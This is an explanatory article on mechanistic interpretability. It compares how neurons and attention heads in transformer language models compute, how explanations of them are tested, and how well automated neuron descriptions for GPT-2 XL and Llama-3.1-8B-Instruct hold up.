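# Neurons and attention heads in language models: which have been explained, and why heads are harder

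## What do a neuron and an attention head each compute?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which do most of their calculating with two kinds of component, neurons and attention heads. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer these calculations. They pick a component, work out what it does to the numbers passing through it, and try to state its role in plain language. They often report progress as a count, such as the number of neurons with a description or heads with a known role. The two counts are hard to compare because a head is a much larger component than a neuron.

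### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still commonly study, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger open-weight model from Meta.

From then on, the vector at each position acts as a running total. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the total after block $i$ as

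$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the block's attention layer and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). This running total is the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the likeliest to come next.

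Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers "read" from it, meaning that they multiply it by a matrix, and "write" to it, meaning that they add a vector. The two kinds of layer divide the work by position. MLP layers process information within one position, while attention layers move it from one position to another, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, put it. (A normalisation step rescales the vector before each layer. The formulas below leave it out.)

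### A neuron

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. It has a vector of input weights $w_{in}$, a bias $b$ and a vector of output weights $w_{out}$. At each position it takes the residual stream $x$ and computes a single number, its activation:

$$a = \sigma(w_{in} \cdot x + b)$$

The neuron then adds $a \, w_{out}$ to the stream. In GPT-2, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ is the GELU, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is positive, and Feldhus and Kopf (2025) follow this convention in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

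At each position, a neuron adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by one number. The text changes only that number. Researchers can study what activates a neuron or how its output affects the model's predictions. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. They identified another from its output weights, which lower the probability of years (whole numbers between 1700 and 2050).

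Llama models use a gated variant with two input vectors, $a = \sigma(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)$, so each neuron has three weight vectors, including its output vector (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*).

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument for treating the single neuron as a unit. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the hidden units, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and get the same output, so there would be no reason to expect a single unit to be more meaningful than a mixture of units. An MLP layer applies the nonlinearity $\sigma$ to each hidden unit separately, so undoing the rotation afterwards generally no longer gives the same output. This makes the neurons' own axes a privileged basis, which is a reason to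 expect individual neurons to be meaningful but doesn't guarantee that they are.

### An attention head

Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its output to the stream. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and works in four steps.

1. At every position $j$ it computes three short vectors from the stream: a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. Their length is the head dimension $d_h$, which is 64 in GPT-2 small and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B.
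2. For the current position $i$ and each position $j$ up to and including it, it computes a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$.
3. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$. The full table of these weights is the attention pattern.
4. It adds up the values with those weights and maps the result back to the width of the stream: $h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$.

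Substituting the first step into the others shows that the four matrices only ever act in pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The score is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in the query position's vector and the key position's vector separately. Each of its terms multiplies a number from one vector by a number from the other. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended position and where in the stream it writes the copy. To account for position, GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start, whereas Llama models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position.

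Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which they run a model that has only attention layers, save every attention pattern, and run the model again with those patterns frozen. The second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens, and the QK circuits have no further effect on it. The separation holds only for one head at a time, because in deeper layers the vectors that a QK circuit compares already contain the outputs of earlier heads.

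In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found heads that illustrate this division while studying how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". These heads, which they named name movers, attend from the last token back to "Mary" and raise the score of the name they attend to. To test the second step alone, they multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by the head's OV matrix, as if the head had attended only to that position. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

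### A worked example with small numbers

A simplified example uses the three-token text "keys over there", after which a model should predict "are". The residual stream in this example has only four numbers per position, which stand for "noun", "plural", "a verb is due" and "predict *are*". One head acts first, then one neuron.

The head has a head dimension of 1. Its query is 3 times the "verb due" number, its key is the "noun" number, its value is the "plural" number, and its output map writes the result back to "plural". At "there", the query is 3. The keys at the three positions are 1, 0 and 0, so the scores are 3, 0 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Only "keys" has a nonzero value, which is 1, so the head adds 0.91 to the "plural" number at "there".

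The neuron has input weights (0, 2, 4, 0), a bias of −5, output weights (0, 0, 0, 3) and a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. At "there", its weighted sum plus the bias is 2 × 0.91 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 0.82. This is positive, so the neuron fires and adds 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 to "predict *are*".

| Residual stream | "keys" | "over" | "there" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
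| After the head | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0.91, 1, 0) |
| After the neuron | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0.91, 1, 2.46) |

If "key" replaces "keys" in the text, the attention weights stay the same, because the QK circuit uses only "noun" and "verb due". But the value becomes 0, so the head moves nothing and the neuron stays at zero. If a second, singular noun replaces "over" instead, the scores at "there" become 3, 3 and 0. The weight on "keys" drops to 0.49 although nothing about "keys" or "there" has changed, the neuron's sum comes to −0.02, and the toy model no longer predicts "are". Softmax weights sum to 1, so raising the score at one position always lowers the weights on the others. Kamath and colleagues point out that explaining why a head attended to one position may therefore also require explaining why it did not attend to the others.

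In the middle column, the query at "over" is 0, so the two available scores tie and the head needlessly copies half of "plural" there. This happens because a head's weights must add up to one even when nothing relevant is present. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads in real models often put the spare weight on a token whose value vector is small, so they copy little information.

### Rank and size

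The toy head could carry only one value between positions. Its QK and OV matrices are 4 × 4, but each has rank 1, which means that it uses only one independent direction. With a head dimension of 2, the head could have carried, for example, grammatical person as well as grammatical number. In GPT-2 small, a neuron writes along one direction of the 768-dimensional residual stream, while a head can write along as many as 64. The head's OV matrix has 768 × 768 entries but a rank of at most 64, because everything the head moves must pass through 64 numbers. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, therefore represent what a head reads and writes as 64-dimensional subspaces of the stream.

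The 64 numbers differ from neurons because no nonlinearity acts on them one by one. $W_V$ and $W_O$ therefore affect the head's behaviour only through their product, which stays the same if one multiplies $W_V$ by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse.

The difference in size follows from the models' published dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues list 12 layers for GPT-2 small, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists 32 layers for Llama-3.1-8B, each with 32 heads and 14,336 neurons. That model's head dimension comes from a configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). The other figures are calculated from these dimensions, and the weight counts ignore biases.

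| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 4,096 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 458,752 |
| Neurons per head | 256 | 448 |
| Head dimension | 64 | 128 |
| Weights in one neuron | 1,536 | 12,288 |
| Weights in one head | 196,608 | 2,097,152 (half of them shared) |

A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. A head has four 768 × 64 matrices, with 196,608 weights in total, as many as 128 neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share their key and value matrices. A head there uses as many weights as about 171 neurons, or 107 if the shared weights are divided among the four heads. Larger models have millions of neurons and thousands of heads. Mistral-Large, whose dimensions appear in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), has about 2.5 million neurons and 8,448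 heads.

A head is a much larger unit than a neuron, so percentages of each can mislead. Wang and colleagues' account of the "Mary" task involves 26 heads, or 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, while 26 neurons would be 0.07% of its neurons. Yet the neurons together hold twice as many weights as the heads in that model, and about four times as many in Llama-3.1-8B, so a complete account of the heads would still leave most of either model unexplained. The number of weights is a crude measure of how much there is to explain, since a head with 196,608 weights may do little more than attend to the previous token. But a head's two circuits and higher rank also make it harder to explain than a neuron.

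### Features, and the tools for finding them

Neither a neuron nor an attention head has to correspond to a single idea. Researchers use the word *feature* for a direction in a model's activations, or a learned unit, that stands for one concept or behaviour. The "plural" number in the toy example is a feature. So is the gender direction in word vectors, which is why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The definition is loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working versions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and did not commit to any.

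A component is *polysemantic* if it has several unrelated roles and *monosemantic* if it has one. The comma neuron is close to monosemantic. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, describes polysemantic neurons in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice. Heads can also be polysemantic, and Avrahamy and colleagues describe most neurons and heads as mixtures of unrelated roles.

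The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) demonstrates it with five features and a vector of two numbers. When the features are often active together, the trained network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When each feature is rarely active, the network can store more of them along overlapping directions. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A negative bias followed by a nonlinearity can cancel an error of that size if few features are active at once.

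Superposition and polysemanticity can each occur without the other. Word vectors can hold features in superposition even though they have no neurons. Two features stored in two neurons are not in superposition, but each neuron responds to both features if the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes.

If features lie across neurons, one can try to recover them with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. From an activation vector $x$ it computes

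$$f = g(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

where $g$ is a nonlinearity and training pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. A second matrix then rebuilds $x$ from the entries that remain. Arora and colleagues used dictionaries eight times as wide as the vectors they rewrite, which for the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B means 32,768 features. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found features for the name of an aunt or uncle, active on "Sally" in "Aunt Sally". The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and the remainder stays unexplained.

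A *transcoder* has a similar sparse dictionary, but researchers train it to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so that it can stand in for the layer. In the toy example, a transcoder would receive (0, 0.91, 1, 0) at "there" and would have to produce the layer's contribution, (0, 0, 0, 2.46), perhaps through one feature for "plural subject, verb due". SAE and transcoder features belong to an added network, so describing one is not the same as describing a neuron, even one in the same MLP layer.

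*Ablation* tests whether a component matters by removing its contribution and measuring what the model loses. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Doing this to the toy head stops "there" from receiving "plural", so the neuron stays at zero. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, and used mean ablation instead. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set, which in their study contained similar sentences with random other names. For a name mover, the average preserves the information that the head is writing a name but removes which name it is.

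## What must an explanation do to count as a success?

An explanation of a neuron or an attention head is usually a short phrase, such as "fires after a comma", and occasionally a program. Researchers call a component "explained" based on very different amounts of evidence. Some have only checked that the phrase fits a few examples, while others have run the model with the explanation in place of the component. The table lists six standards, from the least demanding to the most.

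| Standard | How researchers test it |
|---|---|
| The description fits the strongest examples | People read the passages that activate the component most |
| It predicts behaviour on unseen text | Simulation score for neurons, intersection over union for attention patterns |
| It holds for all kinds of text and all activation strengths | The same scores, or precision and recall, on evenly sampled text from several sources |
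| It says what the component does to the output | Comparison with the tokens that the component makes more or less likely |
| It survives intervention | Changing, removing or isolating the component and measuring what the model does |
| It can replace the component | Running the model on the explanation's predictions |

### Fitting the strongest examples

Researchers usually start by running a model over a large body of text, sorting the passages by how strongly they activate a neuron, and looking for a pattern in the top ten or so. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method can be badly misleading, using BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated unit 221 of BERT's final layer asked what a song meant. Among Wikipedia passages, they were historical statements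 that opened with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and described the unit incorrectly.

Annotators looked for patterns in lists of sentences without knowing whether a list held top-activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 14% of the lists of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the lists for random directions in the model's activation space, which nobody had a reason to think meaningful. Across four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

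Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the datasets occupy separate regions of the activation space, so their top-activating sentences come from different regions. Second, nearby sentences in that space resemble each other, so a list of sentences from one edge tends to share a topic. Third, some annotators saw far more patterns than others, with averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 per list. A few directions did keep their meaning across datasets. The frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four datasets.

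The "neurons" here are entries of BERT's final output vector, not hidden units of an MLP layer, so these percentages don't apply to MLP neurons. The risk of relying on one dataset still applies to them. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reduces this risk by studying neurons that promote one particular next token, using prompts from at least two parts of a mixed collection of text. However, it covers only the neurons' strongest activations.

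### Predicting behaviour on unseen text

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 XL and then tested the descriptions by simulation. A language model receives only the description and a passage, and guesses how strongly the neuron activates at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the guesses $s_i$ and the real activations $a_i$:

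$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 10 and the guesses are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. The means are 3.6 and 2, and the score is $44/\sqrt{99.2 \times 80}$, or about 0.49. The description accounts for the third token but misses the fifth. Doubling every guess would leave the score unchanged, because the score depends only on their relative sizes. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may partly reflect the simulating model's own skill at spotting patterns.

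A head has no single activation to guess. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, instead had a language model write Python programs that take a sentence and return a predicted attention pattern $\hat A$. They scored each program by its intersection over union with the real pattern $A$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

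Suppose a row of the real attention pattern is 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and the program predicts 1, 0, 0. The smaller values at each position add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

This measure counts only attention, not what the head copies. If a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token, a program that always picks that token scores about 0.90, even if everything useful the head copies comes from the other 5%.

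### Covering the whole range

Bills and colleagues computed each score on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a wrong description can pass this test. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five passages all contain "2000", so the mistake can affect the score only if one of the random five contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, and otherwise the description can get a perfect score.

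A neuron's top-activating examples can make a description look more accurate than it is, because they show what the neuron responds to but leave out text that the description covers by mistake. Recall is the share of activating inputs that the description covers, and precision is the share of covered inputs that activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates both measures with a neuron that fires on pets and a set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union here is the number of pictures that are both covered and activating, divided by the number that are at least one of the two.

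| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most human studies measure only recall, because they just ask whether a description matches the top examples.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested the metrics. They took correct descriptions, doubled the number of inputs that each covered by adding random ones, and checked whether the score fell. With evenly sampled inputs, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons. When half the sample came from the top 0.2% of activations, it fell for only 60%. The problem is worst for neurons that rarely fire. Sampling evenly also takes the most compute for these neurons, because a small sample may contain no activations.

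Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On sentences built to test the descriptions, mean precision was only 0.64 and mean recall was 0.50.

A sample can also mislead if it covers only some activation strengths, because a neuron's weak activations may have little to do with its strong ones. The "fuzzing" score from EleutherAI, a research group, addresses this. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature descriptions, a model is given passages that activate the feature at different strengths, with some tokens highlighted, and must decide whether those tokens should activate the feature.

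### Effects on the output

A description can predict a neuron's activations perfectly without saying what the neuron is for. OpenAI's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The description "full stops" fits whether the neuron makes a capital letter more likely to come next or advances a count of sentences. A researcher can tell these apart by raising the activation and seeing which words become more likely. However, Feldhus and Kopf found in 2025 that most automated metrics were still correlational.

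Huang and colleagues turn a description into a causal claim that can fail. They run the prompt "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and insert it into a run on "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. In symbols, for a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$,

$$\tau(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s))$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation on $s$ and $\tau$ reads off the model's answer. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which this holds. They found no task on which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

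### Isolating a circuit or a head

Heads more often enter the literature as part of a circuit, a set of components that a researcher proposes as responsible for one task. The 26 heads behind the "Mary" completion are an example. Arora and colleagues give the two standard measures in normalised form. Let $m$ be the model's average preference for the right answer, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Write $M$ for the whole model, $C$ for the circuit with everything else mean-ablated, $\bar C$ for the reverse, and $\varnothing$ for the model with every component ablated. Then

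$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance on a task the circuit reproduces alone, and completeness measures how much the rest of the model reproduces without the circuit. A perfect circuit therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, if the score for "are" exceeds the score for the alternative by 4 in the whole model, 3 in the circuit alone, 1 in the rest alone and 0 in the fully ablated model, then faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75, and completeness is 1/4, or 0.25.

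*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of why faithfulness isn't enough. Two nodes, A and B, both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful, and choosing the smallest leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Completeness rules out both, because the node left out can do the whole task alone. Setting nodes by hand also rules them out. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces B to 1, the real output becomes 1, but a circuit containing only A still outputs 0.

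Wang and colleagues, who introduced these criteria for circuits, measured completeness differently. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), they removed random parts of the circuit and checked that the circuit and the full model still behaved alike. They also required minimality, meaning that each component must matter once some set of the others is removed. In the two-node example, A passes because removing it breaks the output when B is already missing.

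Faithfulness can also exceed 1. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), 79 heads keep about 60% of the model's margin, while a larger set of 189 produces a bigger margin alone than the intact model does. The components outside the larger set presumably reduce the model's preference for the right answer, so a full account of its behaviour would have to include them.

These measures concern one task. For a single head on ordinary text, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, asked how much of its effect survives when they delete everything except the behaviour they had explained. Their head, in GPT-2 small, mainly lowers the scores of words that the model is about to repeat. They define

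$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Each $D$ is an average KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move from the original model's. $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the shift when only the explained behaviour remains, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the shift after averaging out the head's whole direct contribution to the output. The result was 76.9%.

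The 76.9% figure depends on the choice of measure. When measured by the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token), the explained behaviour recovers 82% of the net change but only 45% of the absolute change. The head raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it, so many discrepancies cancel in the net figure. The same procedure also recovered more than 50% for many other heads, so 76.9% is closer to the baseline than it looks.

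### Replacing the component

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied the strictest test to descriptions of transcoder features. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, and generated a description of each feature. A language model then used the descriptions to predict each feature's activation, and the researchers ran Pythia with these predictions in place of the real activations. Pythia's loss was about as high as when they set the layer's output to zero.

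Their main explanation is that the descriptions are too broad. Only 32 features are active at a time, so a simulator that correctly recognised 99% of inactive features would still wrongly switch on more than 300, about ten times the number really active. The actual simulator recognised only about 80%. Rescaling its guesses to match the true rarity of activations removed many false alarms, but also many correct guesses. A description can therefore score well when tested alone and still be useless alongside thousands of others.

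Hayes and colleagues ran the equivalent test on heads by inserting their programs' attention patterns into the model, starting with the heads whose programs fit best. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the programs did no better than setting the heads' contributions to zero until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues think these heads mostly attend to one token and contribute little. If so, almost any replacement would pass, so the comparison with deletion matters here too.

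### Why neuron and head scores don't share a scale

A simulation score compares two lists of single numbers. Oikarinen and colleagues restrict their framework to units whose activations are single numbers and exclude attention heads. Intersection over union scores a head's QK circuit but not its OV circuit.

The same prediction can also score very differently on different measures. The prediction 1, 0, 0 for the attention row 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 has an intersection over union of 0.54 but a correlation of 0.99. A program that spreads attention evenly over the three tokens would get an intersection over union of 0.46 on that row without using any information about the head, whereas a description that predicts the same activation everywhere has no correlation with the real activations. An intersection over union of 0.7 for a head therefore doesn't make it better explained than a neuron with a simulation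 score of 0.5. Effect explained differs from both scores because it measures changes in the model's output.

Replacing a component with its explanation comes closest to putting neurons and heads on a common scale, because researchers can measure the increase in loss in the same units for both. But a head is a much larger piece of the model than a neuron, and the existing tests replace only part of the computation. Hayes and colleagues' programs replace a head's attention pattern but keep its OV circuit, and Paulo and Belrose's simulator replaces a feature's activations but keeps its learned output direction.

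## How well have individual neurons been described?

At least two language models have a published description for every neuron. OpenAI released descriptions for GPT-2 XL in 2023, and the research lab Transluce released descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, in 2024. Language models wrote both sets because people would take too long. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had an expert describe 100 Llama neurons, which took about 3.6 minutes each. At that pace, describing every neuron in the model would take about 27,500 hours. Most of OpenAI's descriptions were poor by its own measure. Transluce's descriptions score higher, but the evidence for them comes mainly from text on which each neuron fires most strongly.

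### One neuron, step by step

To describe a neuron, such as neuron 8883 in layer 31 of the Llama model, the Transluce pipeline collects text that activates it and has a language model write several candidate descriptions. The pipeline then simulates the neuron's activations from each description, scores the simulations and keeps the best description.

Choi and colleagues ran the model on a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, cut into passages of up to 95 tokens. They used a third to write descriptions and kept the rest for testing. Because a Llama neuron can take both positive and negative values, they saved the passages with each neuron's highest and lowest activations and described the two sets separately. One neuron, for example, is strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest.

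The passages with the strongest positive activations for neuron 8883 include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian explanation of some data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 10 to 20 such passages, with the most active tokens marked by double curly brackets, and had it write a description. They repeated this with different selections of passages to get varied guesses.

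A second model, the simulator, then used each guess to predict the neuron's activations, on a scale from 0 to 10, in 25 new passages. Twenty of these passages were the ones that activated the neuron most in the held-out text, and five were random. These are five of the guesses, slightly shortened, with their simulation scores:

| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
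| tokens with particular capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The four passages are on different topics, but each contains a word with "ab" or its Cyrillic counterpart: "ABLE", "наборов", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito". The guess about capital letters fits only the shareholder notice and the bug report. The guess about stability is wrong because the shared feature is a string of letters, not a meaning. The pipeline keeps the description of word fragments, although even this is more of a list than a rule. Its full version includes "aty" and "EB", which don't contain "ab", and it leaves out the neuron's effect on the output.

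Writing more descriptions of a neuron raises the best score, but the gains shrink quickly, so Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the descriptions. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The original model would need about 150 descriptions per neuron to match the fine-tuned model's 50. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering lowered the scores, perhaps because the descriptions became more alike.

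### The 2023 descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI built the earlier version of this pipeline, in which GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and simulated the activations. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and used the 20 that activated each neuron most.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It reported that more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly. Huang and colleagues report about 1,700 such high-scoring descriptions, covering 0.6% of the neurons, and Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. OpenAI judged most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting", and GPT-4 failed to understand many neurons that the researchers did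 find interesting.

These low scores could mean that GPT-4 was bad at describing neurons or that the neurons had no short description. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger describing models raised the scores only slowly, and that scores fell sharply as the model under study grew. Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the neurons were hard to describe. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe a random direction, which mixes many neurons, then adjusted the direction to fit the activations predicted from the description, and repeated the process. In layer 10, such directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons, so GPT-4 could evidently write high-scoring descriptions when it had something easier to describe. However, the comparison is biased towards the directions, because the procedure optimised the same score that was used to judge them.

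Many of the descriptions were also too broad. Making a description too broad rarely lowers its simulation score, as the example of the years 2000 and 2001 showed. OpenAI credits Leo Gao, one of the researchers, with noticing the problem first.

### A stricter test of the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. As noted earlier, they found a mean precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each description covers and write a sentence around each one. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. When they checked the sentences by hand, more than 95% were valid.

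The errors are easy to recognise. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, described as "the word *most*", fired in "for most people" but not in "the most talented artist".

The descriptions are still informative. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, while descriptions assigned to random neurons scored zero. Huang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a description's simulation score and its F1 score. But all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

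The test is somewhat unfair on recall because it counts any activation above zero as firing, whereas Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe only the strongest activations. If a neuron fires strongly on one thing and weakly on many others, each weak response lowers recall. This objection doesn't apply to precision. If a neuron is described as firing on days of the week but its activation on "Thursday" is zero or below, the description is wrong about "Thursday" at any threshold.

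Many of the descriptions are also vague. More than 30% of the 307,200 contain the phrase "related to" or similarly unclear wording, such as "mentions of pizza and related food items". No one can check that description against text about lasagne until someone decides whether lasagne counts as a related food item. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for descriptions.

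They also tested whether the descriptions help find the neurons the model uses for a task. They chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that together account for 27% of the descriptions, and gave the model tasks that depend on them, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They then swapped the activations of selected neurons between prompts, as in the earlier example of the years. Neurons selected by their descriptions did about as well as random neurons, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons selected by measuring which ones responded to the concept did far better on every task. So the layers contained neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the descriptions were little help in finding them.

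### All the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Choi and colleagues described the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons, keeping the best of 25 guesses for each. Generating the text cost $15,951 and the simulations cost $5,174, which together come to about $0.046 per neuron. The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, whereas in GPT-2 XL later layers had seemed harder to describe.

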